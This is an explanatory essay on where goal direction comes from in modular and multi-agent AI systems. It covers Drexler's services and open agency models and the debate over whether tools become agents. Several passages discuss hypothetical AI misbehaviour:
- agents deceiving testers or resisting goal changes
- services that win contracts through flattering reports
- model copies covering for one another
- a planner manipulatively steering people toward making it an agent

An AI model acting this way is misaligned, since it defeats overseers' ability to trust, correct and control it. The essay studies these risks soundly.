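# Goal direction in modular AI systems built from separate skills

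## What modules, goals and agents are

A modular AI system consists of parts, called modules or skills, that each do one kind of task and exchange only limited inputs and outputs with the rest. One module might read scans, another write letters, and another search a database. Several modules or agents that work together form a composite system.

A system built from separate skills needs goal direction, meaning whatever makes its actions work together toward an outcome. For example, a forecast and a letter shorten a queue only if something uses the forecast to send the right letter to the right patient. Goal direction could come from an agent above the modules, from the people who use the system, or from the way the modules interact. Its source matters for safety as well as engineering, because a machine with its own goal might pursue it against the wishes of the people it works for.

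Writers use "agent" in different senses. *Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's (2023) textbook on artificial intelligence, applies the word to everything from thermostats to companies. *Decomposing Agency* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test, which counts something as an agent if people can predict it more easily by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For questions about goal direction, a narrower sense is more useful, in which an agent is a system that chooses actions in the world to bring about an outcome.

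A unified agent holds the overall goal, plans for it and uses all the skills itself. An integrating agent sits inside a composite system, holds the overall goal and directs the other parts. An orchestrator splits a task, assigns the pieces and collects the results, whether or not it has goals beyond that task. Much of the dispute about modular systems is about whether a good enough orchestrator has to be an integrating agent.

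### Flat, modular and hierarchical designs

Poole and Mackworth define modularity as the extent to which people can break a system down into interacting modules and understand each one separately. They call a system flat if it has no internal organisation, modular if its parts make sense on their own, and hierarchical if those parts break down into simpler parts, and so on down to elementary actions.

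Poole and Mackworth's running example is a robot that delivers coffee. In a flat design, the robot does all its reasoning at one level of detail. In a modular design, it divides the job into subtasks such as picking up the coffee, moving from the corridor to the lab and putting the coffee down. In a hierarchical design, a top level plans the robot's day and lower levels work out each errand, down to the signals for the wheels and gripper. Poole and Mackworth hold that complex tasks require some hierarchy, and they compare the robot to a large organisation, whose leaders would be overwhelmed by detail without a hierarchy.

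That claim is about how to divide up work, and it doesn't specify who or what holds the goal. The top level of a hierarchy can be a fixed script. The textbook's "flat" also differs from flat coordination, in which agents of equal standing divide the work among themselves. Such a team has no boss but is still modular in the textbook's sense.

### Four jobs in one hospital

Suppose a hospital manager in England asks an AI system to cut waiting times. The system has five modules. One analyses data to find where patients wait longest, and one forecasts how many new patients will arrive. A scheduling module fills clinics and operating theatres, a drafting module writes letters, and a messaging module sends them and sorts the replies. None of the five has the task of shortening waits. Turning the manager's request into shorter waits involves four further jobs.

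Someone or something has to set the goal, and "cut waiting times" is too vague to work from. The official English target is that 92% of patients wait no more than 18 weeks, but only about 65% of waits are currently within that limit, according to Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*. A system could instead aim to lower the average wait, the longest wait, or the number of people on the list, and it can improve one of these without improving the others. Treating the quick cases first lowers the average but leaves the hard cases waiting. The list can shrink without any treatment, because hospitals also shorten it by finding errors. They are paid £33 for each additional recorded wait they end by checking their lists, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Surgery* (2026).

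The system then has to turn the goal into well-defined tasks. The AI company Anthropic built a research tool in which a lead agent assigns searches to subagents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that the lead agent at first gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic's engineers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

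Modules also conflict. The scheduling module proposes to fill every theatre slot in January, while the forecasting module predicts a wave of emergencies, which is a reason to leave slots empty. Each output is correct by its own measure. An arbitration rule, a fixed procedure that decides which module acts when several could, might resolve this conflict by always protecting emergency capacity. But some conflicts are between the goals themselves, and no rule about modules removes those. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) argues that the government's competing demands on the health service make it unlikely to achieve any of its goals.

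Finally, something has to judge when the work is done. A waiting list can get shorter without anyone being treated, because patients who miss a first appointment can be removed from it, as can duplicate entries. An AI system that checked only the list's length would count these removals as progress. Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* warns that public data cannot show how many of the removals without a recorded treatment reflect completed care. Westminster Brief's *Waiting Lists* (2026) records a minister's answer in the House of Commons that over 85% of all removals result from patient care. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns only removals without a recorded treatment.

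### Who can do each job

Any of the four jobs can go to a person, a fixed rule, an orchestrator or an agent with goals of its own. In the hospital the possibilities look like this:

| Job | A person | A fixed rule | An orchestrator | An agent with its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The manager chooses "92% within 18 weeks" | The software loads the national target each April | It turns a vague request into a measurable target | It picks the target that best serves an aim it already has |
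| Breaking the goal into tasks | The manager writes a task list | Every run follows the same sequence: analyse, forecast, schedule, write, send | It splits each request afresh | It plans the tasks and adds some that nobody requested, such as bidding for more theatre time |
| Deciding between modules | A duty manager chooses | Emergency capacity always wins | It compares both proposals with the request | It favours the proposal that advances its own aim |
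| Judging when the work is done | A doctor reviews a sample of closed cases | The run stops at 92%, or after 30 days | It checks the results against the request and sends weak ones back | It carries on until it reaches its own aim |

Real designs combine features from different columns. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) classifies business processes by whether a human, a rule-based system or an AI agent orchestrates them, and separately by who carries out each activity. In one example, a detective keeps control of an investigation but leaves the search of criminal records to rule-based software and the analysis of digital evidence to an AI agent. The orchestrator in *LIFE* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents, itself spans two columns because it applies either predefined rules or learned policies to decide when to stop, when to escalate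 a problem and which of several competing objectives comes first.

A system can also work without an orchestrator. Dumas and colleagues describe a pattern in which each task emits a signal and agents select the tasks that suit them. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes five designs, including one in which agents read from and write to a shared store without a coordinator. Such a system still needs a way to stop, which can be a time limit, a rule such as "stop after several rounds without new findings", or an agent whose only task is to decide whether the answer is good enough. Anthropic warns that designers who treat stopping as an afterthought get systems that loop endlessly or halt arbitrarily.

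The systems in the last two columns of the table are the hardest to tell apart in practice. An orchestrator and an agent with its own goals may behave identically as long as the request and the agent's goals call for the same actions. Their behavior differs once the request ends or changes.

### Agency in separable pieces

The hospital example divides up the work of direction. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas divide up the agent instead. They expect any effective agent to have four features, which they illustrate with someone making tea:

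- goals, or what it is trying to bring about (a cup of tea);
- implementation capacity, the means to carry out an action (hands and legs);
- situational awareness, an understanding of the world that bears on the goals (knowing where to find the kettle);
- planning capacity, the ability to choose actions that further the goals, given the available actions and that understanding (deciding to go down to the kitchen and boil some water).

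In a person, the features of agency may be intertwined, but the paper argues that they need not be. Different components can supply different features, with "scaffolding" to connect the components and pass information between them. People already divide agency this way. Someone who consults a coach keeps their own goals and knowledge of the situation, and gets only planning from outside. A patient who goes to a doctor for tests and follows the prescribed treatment gets both awareness and planning from the doctor. A company, as a legal entity, has a goal (shareholder value) and the formal power to act, while its board of directors does the thinking. An employee who builds a website to a client's brief contributes skill, local knowledge and some planning, but did not choose the project. In an extreme case, a doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes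 from the patient's wishes.

The paper's most important claim, based on this, is that a system could produce useful plans for a user's goals without in any meaningful sense having goals of its own. The paper describes planning capacity as a function that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a description of an action that would help. Google Maps does this for journeys without wanting to travel. Humans can do something similar, since a homeowner with no wish to burgle can work out how a burglar would break in.

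The argument shows that goal-free planning is coherent, but Cotton-Barratt and Douglas acknowledge that it doesn't show developers will achieve it. It might be hard to build a planner that is strong across all subjects without accidentally including some goal-directed element, and its plans could then serve ulterior motives. Developers could also build in such motives deliberately. Clean separation is also difficult because a good planner often needs to plan how to find out more, which makes planning, awareness and the ability to act depend on one another. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas present the four features as one of several possible rough divisions, and a year later one of them remarked that they had asked many more questions in the essay than they had answered.

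### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. Turning it into an agent requires only instructions, tools and a loop. The instructions, or system prompt, set the model's role and goal. The tools are programs it can call, such as a web search or, in the hospital, the booking system. At each step the model processes the instructions and everything that has happened so far, then outputs either an answer or a request to run a tool. Ordinary software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as complete or when the loop reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

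Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps. It calls a system a workflow if code written in advance determines the steps. The same model can be used in either. The hospital's software is a workflow if it always runs its modules in one order, and an agent if a model decides after each result what to do next.

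One model can also fill many roles, so counting the agents in a system doesn't show how many models it uses. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes each agent as a triple (*b*, *p*, *τ*), where *b* is the underlying model, *p* the system prompt and *τ* the set of tools. According to the paper, all the agents in most current multi-agent systems share the same *b*. For example, the system in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) solves mathematics problems using generators, verifiers and refiners that bid for work instead of relying on a coordinator. By default, all of them run on one Gemini model.

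*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* gives a short proof that a single agent can play every role in turn if the roles differ only in their prompts and tools. At each step, both arrangements give the same model the same prompt and history, so each possible reply has the same probability, and by induction so does each possible transcript. The proof needs three conditions: tools must return predictable results, the choice of who goes next must depend only on the visible history, and both arrangements must share any randomness in the model's replies. It also assumes that every role reads the same running history. This excludes modules in the strict sense, which see only a small part of what the others do, whereas a single agent playing all the roles in one conversation sees everything done in each of them.

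*MAS-Orchestra* (2026) instead counts a system as a single agent if one model instance pursues one goal in one control loop, however many tools it uses, and as a multi-agent system if several agents with "their own goals" interact. But such a goal is often just a line in a prompt that another program wrote. In *Orchestral AI* (2026), a framework for building agents, one agent calls another exactly as it would call a tool, and the second agent has no information about whether a person or a program made the request.

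### Three views and five questions

In one view, people set the goals and AI supplies the skills, as in comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's 2019 model of general intelligence as a growing set of services. Others expect useful systems to become unified agents, whatever their designers intend. Still others think direction can come from the modules themselves, as it does in behaviour-based robots, which act sensibly without a central planner. These views differ on five questions: whether a group of goal-directed modules counts as one agent, whether modules need a coordinator, whether one general model does better than a set of specialists, whether people must supply the overall goal, and how a group of AI agents could end up pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

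## The view that people set the goals and AI supplies the skills

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, has given the best-known account of how AI could be general without a central agent. He shared it with AI safety researchers as a series of documents between 2016 and 2018, then collected them in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He was responding to a scenario that shaped much of the field's thinking, in which one AI system improves itself until it surpasses people at everything and then pursues its own goal in the world. He calls such a system an AGI agent, after "artificial general intelligence". It is a unified agent that can also redesign itself.

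Drexler starts from the tasks AI systems already perform, which he calls services. A service is done for a client, which can be a person or another program, and it normally has limits on its time and resources. As developers automate more tasks, services come closer to covering everything people want done. Drexler calls that limit comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He means the model both as a description of how developers work and as advice to keep working that way. The advice might still be good even if developers abandoned services for unified agents and the description no longer held.

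### How a set of services can be general

Drexler argues that a set of specialised AI services can be general as a whole, because it includes the service of building new services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his report gives the example of a service that runs presidential campaigns better than any human but cannot design a rocket, just as Photoshop cannot run a spreadsheet. In Drexler's view, a client who finds no service that can design a rocket can ask for a new one that does.

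This reply depends on separating learning from performance. People call children intelligent because they learn quickly, and experts intelligent because they perform well. A person learns and performs with the same brain, so gaining a skill changes the person. Software can separate the two, because one system can train another, which can then do its job without learning anything further. Drexler therefore treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and no single system has to contain them all. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C in CAIS ("comprehensive") plays the role of the G in AGI ("general").

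Many new services would combine existing ones. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions, for example, needs separate components for vision, planning, speech recognition and working out what the passenger meant. With thousands of components available, developers need a way to find the right ones. Drexler suggests that software could represent tasks and services as points in one high-dimensional space, with related ones close together, and pass each request to the services nearest to it. The same matching could send an unfamiliar task to services that develop new services.

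Several services would work together to develop a new one. Suppose the hospital manager trying to cut waiting times wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. A consulting service would ask the manager what the predictions are for and propose designs. Other services would build and train the candidates, and rival services would look for faults, such as a tendency to assume that patients who live far away won't come. A model of human approval, trained on records of what people praise and object to, could flag a design that the public would find unfair. After testing, the hospital would install the best candidate, and the predictor's mistakes would guide the next version. The finished predictor would contain none of the services that built it and would stay the same until someone replaced it.

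Some services, such as self-driving cars, are agents. But Drexler regards agents as products of AI development and sees no need for an agent to run that development. He also thinks a system can be extremely capable without being an agent. His main example is translation. A superb translation system would need to know chemistry to translate a chemistry book, and would benefit from knowing more about history and human motives than any person does. It would still be a function that takes in one string of characters and returns another.

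Translation is an easy case, however, because the source text defines the task. Running a hospital for years also involves deciding which tasks to do, and critics of the services model argue that much complex work doesn't divide into parts whose interfaces people can specify in advance.

### Recursive improvement without an agent

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Drexler agrees that this could happen, but he denies that it requires a machine that improves itself. His argument has three steps:

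- By assumption, advances in AI make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
- The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
- Therefore advances in AI make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research, a little at a time.

None of these steps requires an agent. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips, and no task requires competence in all the others. When Drexler wrote, programs already outperformed human experts at designing some neural networks and choosing the settings for training them, although people still had to define the range of options to search. Each program of this kind speeds up the research that produces its successors. The technology as a whole improves without any program having to redesign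 itself, much as factories use better machine tools to make better machine tools.

Drexler also argues that an AI system able to redesign itself would have to be good at designing AI systems. Its developers would have seen that skill emerging in weaker predecessors and used it in their ordinary research. By the time anyone could build a dangerous self-improving agent, they would already have fast automated research, so the agent would not give them that capability any sooner.

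He also expects the pressure for efficiency to keep components focused. Optimising a component for a bounded task means cutting computation that doesn't serve the task, so he expects the parts of an AI development system to have no spare computation for plans of world domination. He also thinks development could be fast without losing human oversight, because a better algorithm has no effect on the world until someone builds it into a product. Basic research could therefore run fast with little supervision while people guide each application.

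If its first premise is true, the three-step argument shows that rapid improvement doesn't need an agent, but it leaves open whether developers will keep the research tasks in separate systems if one general system can do them all more cheaply. The efficiency argument assumes that the training objective captures the task, but a component that gets high scores by exploiting a flaw in its tests is also efficient.

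### What a unified agent would add

Drexler holds that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" for work outside research either. Users care about the scope, quality, reliability and cost of what AI does for them, and a set of services that can extend itself can meet the same needs as an AGI agent. The agent would need all the same functions, including the equivalent of an AI research laboratory and some way of coordinating its many skills. Combining them in one agent hides their complexity without reducing it. It also makes the job harder, because everything has to fit inside one autonomous system whose goals must motivate all the useful tasks and no others.

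Separate components also give developers more ways to make a system safe. Developers can test each component in several settings, limit the information it receives, control what it remembers and restore an earlier version. They can also ask for competing proposals and have independent systems look for flaws in them. Tests on part of a unified agent are harder to interpret, since an agent with its own goals may have a reason to deceive the testers.

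Drexler's conclusion is close to true by definition as a claim about capability. He counts coordination and a seamless interface among the services, so a complete set would look to its users much like a helpful AGI agent. Anyone who thinks an AGI agent could do more, he writes, either misunderstands the model or rejects it, for example as infeasible or incoherent. The main question is therefore whether the model is feasible. His main evidence is that software engineers build very large systems from parts with defined interfaces. This is good evidence that the approach can work, but weaker evidence that it would match a unified agent on cost and performance.

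Many people dream of creating an AGI agent, and he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. Advanced services would make this easier, but he hopes that equally advanced security services would exist by then.

### The risks Drexler concedes

Drexler warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, give criminals and other bad actors new powers, disrupt jobs and businesses, and produce applications that please the people they harm. He cites games designed to be addictive and messages optimised for appeal with no regard for truth.

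He also concedes that services linked together might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, which bears more directly on his own model than his other concessions do. Suppose one AI service reports to the hospital's managers on how well the others perform, and suppliers keep whichever versions of their services win renewed contracts. After enough rounds, the surviving combination could be one in which flattering reports get every contract renewed, even though no service has the goal of staying in use.

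Drexler offers no test for when this will happen. He sees no clear line between agents and non-agents, and calls for research on how to design stable, transparent systems and on which features could make a system behave like an agent. He argues that developers can avoid such surprises among stable components more easily than they can control a self-modifying agent that may be working against them. The comparison is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often the surprises would occur.

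### The open agency model

By 2023 a single large language model could do many different jobs, and Drexler proposed a way to organise such models for large projects. His open agency model separates roles that a unified agent would combine: exploratory planning, strategic decision-making, project management, task performance, reporting and auditing. This arrangement resembles an agency in the sense of an organisation, with AI systems in many of the roles.

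Drexler has in mind projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. If a company wanted a new vaccine factory, the work could go like this:

1. The directors decide what they want, for example a certain number of doses a year by a certain date and within a budget. They give this goal to several AI models as a prompt.
2. The models do the exploratory planning. They produce many plans, with different sites, equipment and suppliers, and the company will discard most of them.
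3. Other models compare the plans and look for flaws. The directors then make the strategic decision, perhaps choosing a more expensive site because it leaves room to expand.
4. A project manager, human or AI, breaks the chosen plan into tasks, each with a schedule, a budget and someone accountable for it.
5. Specialised agents perform the tasks. One designs the pipework and another orders the steel, and neither has the authority to do anything else.
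6. A reporting system records the progress and the costs.
7. Independent auditors check the reports against invoices, deliveries and inspections.
8. The directors use the results to continue, revise the plan or stop.

People choose the goal, the plan and any major revision, while most of the work in between can proceed without them. Drexler expects leaders to want to keep these choices, because strategy usually moves slowly enough for people to make them. In his 2018 talk, he applied the idea to a deliberately hard case, a military commander who wants AI to help plan a campaign. The commander states how much weight to give civilian deaths, international opinion and the effect on enemy forces, and the system returns options that fit those priorities without having to infer what the commander wants.

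Drexler contrasts the two designs on four points:

| | Unified agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | They are internal to the agent, and by default include gaining power | People supply them as prompts |
| Plans | They are internal, possibly unreadable and in effect secret | Several models write them out, and independent critics help people choose |
| Actions | One agent performs them, possibly against opposition | Various agents take small steps within set limits |
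| Control | People face a powerful agent that may deceive them | Independent monitors find problems, and people revise the plan |

Much of the expected gain in safety comes from passing plans between components. Because other systems have to carry out a plan, the planner must write it in a form they can use, and people can reject a poorly explained plan. Goals should also be easier to change, because a planning model given a new goal produces a new plan, while an agent pursuing a goal may resist attempts to change it. Drexler accepts unified agents for narrow tasks such as driving, which a single person does by making quick decisions.

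In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares the arrangement to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, although no single person understood the whole project. He argues that institutions use authority, delegation and review to get reliable work from people without controlling their thoughts. AI systems could work under the same kind of structure, an aim he summed up in the title of a 2025 essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

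The proposal separates roles, but the systems that fill them need not be narrow. Drexler writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The same powerful model could do the planning, the criticism and the auditing, in separate runs with different instructions. This makes the proposal much easier to build than one that needs a different system for every skill, but it also makes it more important to keep the roles independent. Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so an auditor may miss the same flaw as the planner. If the copies shared a hidden aim, they might also cover for one another. In the later essay, Drexler proposes using systems with different training, giving them opposing roles and restricting communication between them. A single agent that plays every role in one conversation lacks that restriction on communication.

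Drexler claims that merging the roles into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and that any gain in simplicity would be illusory. He supports this mostly by analogy with human organisations, which only partly fits. Companies divide work partly because no one has the time or knowledge to do all of it, a limit that may not apply to a powerful model. They also do it so that nobody audits their own work, and that reason still applies to AI. One reader of *The Open Agency Model* commented that the proposal was not technically grounded and asked for a deeper comparison with unified agents, drawing on fields including control theory, game theory and political science.

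### What language models changed

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 critique, says the report's biggest gap is that it doesn't discuss foundation models, the large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. The critique says the report gives the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. It still accepts many parts of the report, perhaps including its core.

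Drexler himself revised the case in 2023. He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but by then a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He concluded that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can fit one model to a role with some extra training or just a prompt.

In 2019, Drexler argued that packing every function into one agent would be harder than building services. Language models later showed how one system could have a broad range of abilities, and he accepted that this undercut his argument significantly, though not decisively. He also granted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them even though services had reduced their value. He still considered unified agents both riskier and harder to build than equally capable open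 agencies, but after these concessions his argument depends more on the claim about risk.

Language models also changed Drexler's assessment of the risks. They learned a great deal about the world from text alone, which he found less worrying than training agents by trial and error in open environments. But models that can imitate people can also imitate dangerous ones, and in a note to his open agency proposal, he observes that characters simulated by language models have threatened their perceived enemies and talked of world conquest. He therefore doubts that agents based on language models are the best starting point for safe AI, and suggests giving the models roles within a structure that limits the damage they can do.

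### From services to orchestrated systems

Drexler has since given large general models a central role in his account, in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays that began in 2024. *Orchestrating Intelligence*, from June 2025, presents generality as one more specialised role, in which a large model interprets the request, keeps track of the context and delegates work to smaller models that know more about particular subjects.

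Drexler supports this with a calculation about cost. The computing power *C* needed to train a model grows with its number of parameters *N* times the amount of training text *D*. Developers get the best results by increasing *D* in proportion to *N*, so *C* grows roughly as *N*². A model one tenth the size therefore takes about one hundredth as much computing power to train. The computing power for one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. Together, the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters, and Drexler infers that they could hold 10 to 100 times as much information. They would also do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

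The estimate of information is probably too high, because every specialist model has to learn grammar and basic facts, and the total counts that knowledge many times. The calculation also leaves out the human expertise required. Someone who knows the subject has to choose the training data and check the results, and such people rarely know how to train AI models. Drexler cites this and the difficulty of coordinating specialised models as reasons for their limited results up to 2025. He expects AI assistants to ease both problems.

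One of Drexler's examples is Biomni, a biomedical research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Another is NovelSeek, a group of agents from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that develops training methods and model designs for particular scientific tasks. NovelSeek fits the 2019 account of recursive improvement fairly well, because its agents help build other AI systems. However, orchestration brings a new risk. Drexler notes that a model with minimal abilities of its own could direct enormous AI resources, and rules aimed at the most capable individual models might not cover it.

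By around the start of 2026 Drexler was making a stronger claim. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that AI systems with multiple components "have become dominant" and that orchestration has become central. In support he cites Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024). *The shift from models to compound AI systems* reported that developers were increasingly getting state-of-the-art results from such systems. This shows a trend in early 2024 but doesn't establish dominance two years later. The 2025 essay offers a broader survey of the industry, but Drexler took it from an AI-written summary of an AI-written report and warns readers not to cite its details as facts.

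Even if compound systems dominate, that doesn't show that people or fixed procedures direct them. A language model running in a loop with a search engine and a code editor is a compound system, but if the model also holds the overall goal and plans how to reach it, the system is a unified agent with good tools. Biomni has many components, but one language model coordinates them. Drexler answers that current "agentic" systems perform assigned tasks and don't pursue goals of their own. That may be true, but it is a claim about the systems' behavior, which counting their components can't confirm.

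### What Drexler leaves unexplored

Cotton-Barratt, who co-wrote *Decomposing Agency* after long engagement with Drexler's ideas, sees his recent work as a map of what people could build. On this reading, in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler is neither quite predicting how developers will build AI nor quite prescribing how they should. The spread of unified agents would then not refute him, but his work would also give little guidance on how likely the alternatives are. Cotton-Barratt lists several questions that Drexler touches on at most briefly:

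- When would people want agents, even with many powerful non-agentic systems available?
- Will the trend towards very large models leave only a few companies able to compete, and how concentrated will the economy become?
- Which of the many effects that Drexler describes will come first?
- How might a world with such powerful technology go badly wrong?
- Where does the path ahead branch, and what could people do to influence which branch they take?
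- What technical or policy work would be especially valuable?

Drexler partly answers the question about agents. People want them for work such as driving, where decisions come too fast for anyone to review. He also expects that some people may build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. It may be more common for a user who could choose between plans to find it tedious and ask the AI to do that too. Each time, this may be a sensible way to save effort. An open agency whose directors always approve the top-ranked plan would still have separate planners and auditors, but in practice people would no longer set its direction.

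## The view that useful systems become unified agents

Directors who approve every top-ranked plan could save more time by letting the system carry out the plans as well. Several writers expect most useful AI systems to develop in this direction, until one agent holds the goal and uses all the skills itself. Their arguments start from different premises, so a good reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

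### An AI that acts instead of advising

The dispute predates Drexler's report. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could work in "tool mode". As he described them, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. His model for advanced AI was Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user.

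The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat tools on both value and intelligence. The argument about value rests partly on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person's review takes up a fraction *h* of the time for each decision, no improvement in the AI can make the process more than 1/*h* times as fast. As the AI gets faster, the review takes up a larger share of the time, so removing it speeds up the process more. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes one minute to check it. Removing the person would save a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole process takes 1.09 minutes, and removing the person would make it about twelve times as fast.

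People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and the human contribution shrank to preparing openings.

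The argument about speed is strong for share trading or online recommendations, where decisions are quick and numerous. It is much weaker for planning a new hospital clinic that takes months to staff, because a manager who spends an afternoon reviewing the plan hardly delays the clinic. Drexler's open agency keeps people in charge of such decisions.

### Choosing what to compute and learn

Gwern makes the more unusual claim that agents will also be better at the thinking itself. Producing a good answer involves many choices, such as which parts of the input to focus on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and how to design the network. A system that learns to make these choices well gets more out of the same resources.

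The gain can be large when a program chooses the examples it learns from. Suppose a program must learn the blood-test score above which patients need treatment, and an expert must label each example. If the scores lie evenly between 0 and 1, a program that learns from random patients needs roughly 1/*ε* labels to locate the cutoff within *ε*. A program that chooses its own patients needs only about log₂(1/*ε*), because it can request a label at the middle of the remaining range and halve that range each time. For a precision of 0.001, that is about 10 labels instead of about 1,000.

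Gwern also cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which brought it to a professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. Human records leave out lines of play too bad for any competent player to try. A program trained only on those records can respond badly when an opponent tries one, whereas a program that explores will have encountered such positions before.

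Gwern adds a short proof that agents can always match tools. Let *T* be the set of strategies that only give answers, and *A* the larger set that also includes strategies that act. Because an agent can always decline to act, *A* contains everything in *T*, so the best strategy in *A* is at least as good as the best in *T*. Gwern calls the proof trivial and attaches conditions to it, including enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help. The argument depends heavily on these conditions, because the proof compares the best members of the two sets, and training may not find the best member of the larger one. Gwern accepts that agents are harder to implement and can need much more computing power to train.

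Gwern's examples support giving AI systems control over their own computation and data, but that is much less than giving one of them an overall goal. Most of the choices on his list take place inside a computation or a training run. The program that picks the next blood sample makes decisions, but those decisions aren't aimed at changing anything in the hospital. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a detailed summary of Drexler's report, made the related point that in a world of services, some would exist to improve the others, so the collection would benefit from better thinking without becoming one agent. Shah still expected large gains from removing the boundaries between services.

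Gwern would dispute that boundary, using Karnofsky's example of Google Maps. Google presumably tests versions of Maps on its users, and their responses feed back into the service. The routes it suggests also change the traffic it measures. Gwern therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent" whose hidden reward is traffic and advertising revenue. That description fits the combination of the company, its software and the drivers who use it better than it fits the route planner, which doesn't need to represent revenue.

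### A planner whose best plan is to act

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that a planning tool might recommend turning itself into an agent. If someone asks the tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, those resources include the tool itself, which may be more capable than anyone else on hand. For almost any goal, a very good plan is therefore to make the tool an agent with that goal, and the plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. The tool might not recommend this openly. Its plan could instead lead people to copy the software into an agent, or to consult the tool so often that they end up carrying out its decisions.

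In the hospital, the tool might advise the manager to give it control of the booking system. That could be perfectly good advice.

One commenter on the post objected that people can tell a tool to do one finite thing and stop, and that creating an agent would violate the instruction to stop. But a tool can write "make me an agent" and then stop, so the instruction limits how long the tool runs but not what it can propose. Armstrong maintained that a planner in a toy case certainly could rank this plan highest, but other commenters doubted that people can learn much from such hypothetical cases. He accepted that it was an open question how far the toy case applies to real systems.

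A person still has to accept the plan, so it matters a great deal whether the tool is rewarded for disguising it. In his 2019 report, Drexler distinguished two ways to score a plan. Developers can score it by how good the results would be *if* the client adopted it, or by the results of giving the advice, which depend partly on how likely the client is to agree. Only the second score rewards a tool for manipulative wording. Drexler conceded that competition may favour persuasive advice anyway. If Armstrong's argument is right, good planners trained with the safer score will often suggest building agents, but the manager can refuse.

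### Services that converge on one agent

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the services model with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services could take over most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system outperforms people at nearly everything. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

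One of Ngo's examples was writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise that impression as he wrote, and draw on broad background knowledge. He couldn't see how to split that work between an understanding service and a writing service. He accepted modules but objected to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and what passes between them, because systems that learn their own internal structure tend to do better. Without that requirement, he pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination could be as dangerous as any other agent.

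He also expected services to merge because they need the same abilities. People use most of the same abilities for most tasks. A single system with those abilities would avoid duplicating them across services, and if it could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, nobody would have to train a new service for each one.

Even if developers build many limited services, something has to combine them for unfamiliar tasks. Ngo's essay calls this an overseer. It would need broad knowledge of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor long plans, so it would be hard to keep within the limits that make other services safe. If the overseer had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal, which would make it an integrating agent.

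Ngo concluded that the services model might describe the early steps well but the dangerous period badly. He later sketched how this could happen. Companies would apply narrow AI to every industry, but the services would never become fully general, and separate research on agents would eventually overtake them.

Drexler would probably answer, as Ngo anticipated, that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. The dispute is then about how well such a division performs. In correspondence with Shah, Drexler argued that skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct connections, so little is lost by separating them. He added that any mechanism that joins skills inside an agent could also join services. For example, services could exchange lists of numbers instead of words, and developers could train frequently used combinations together.

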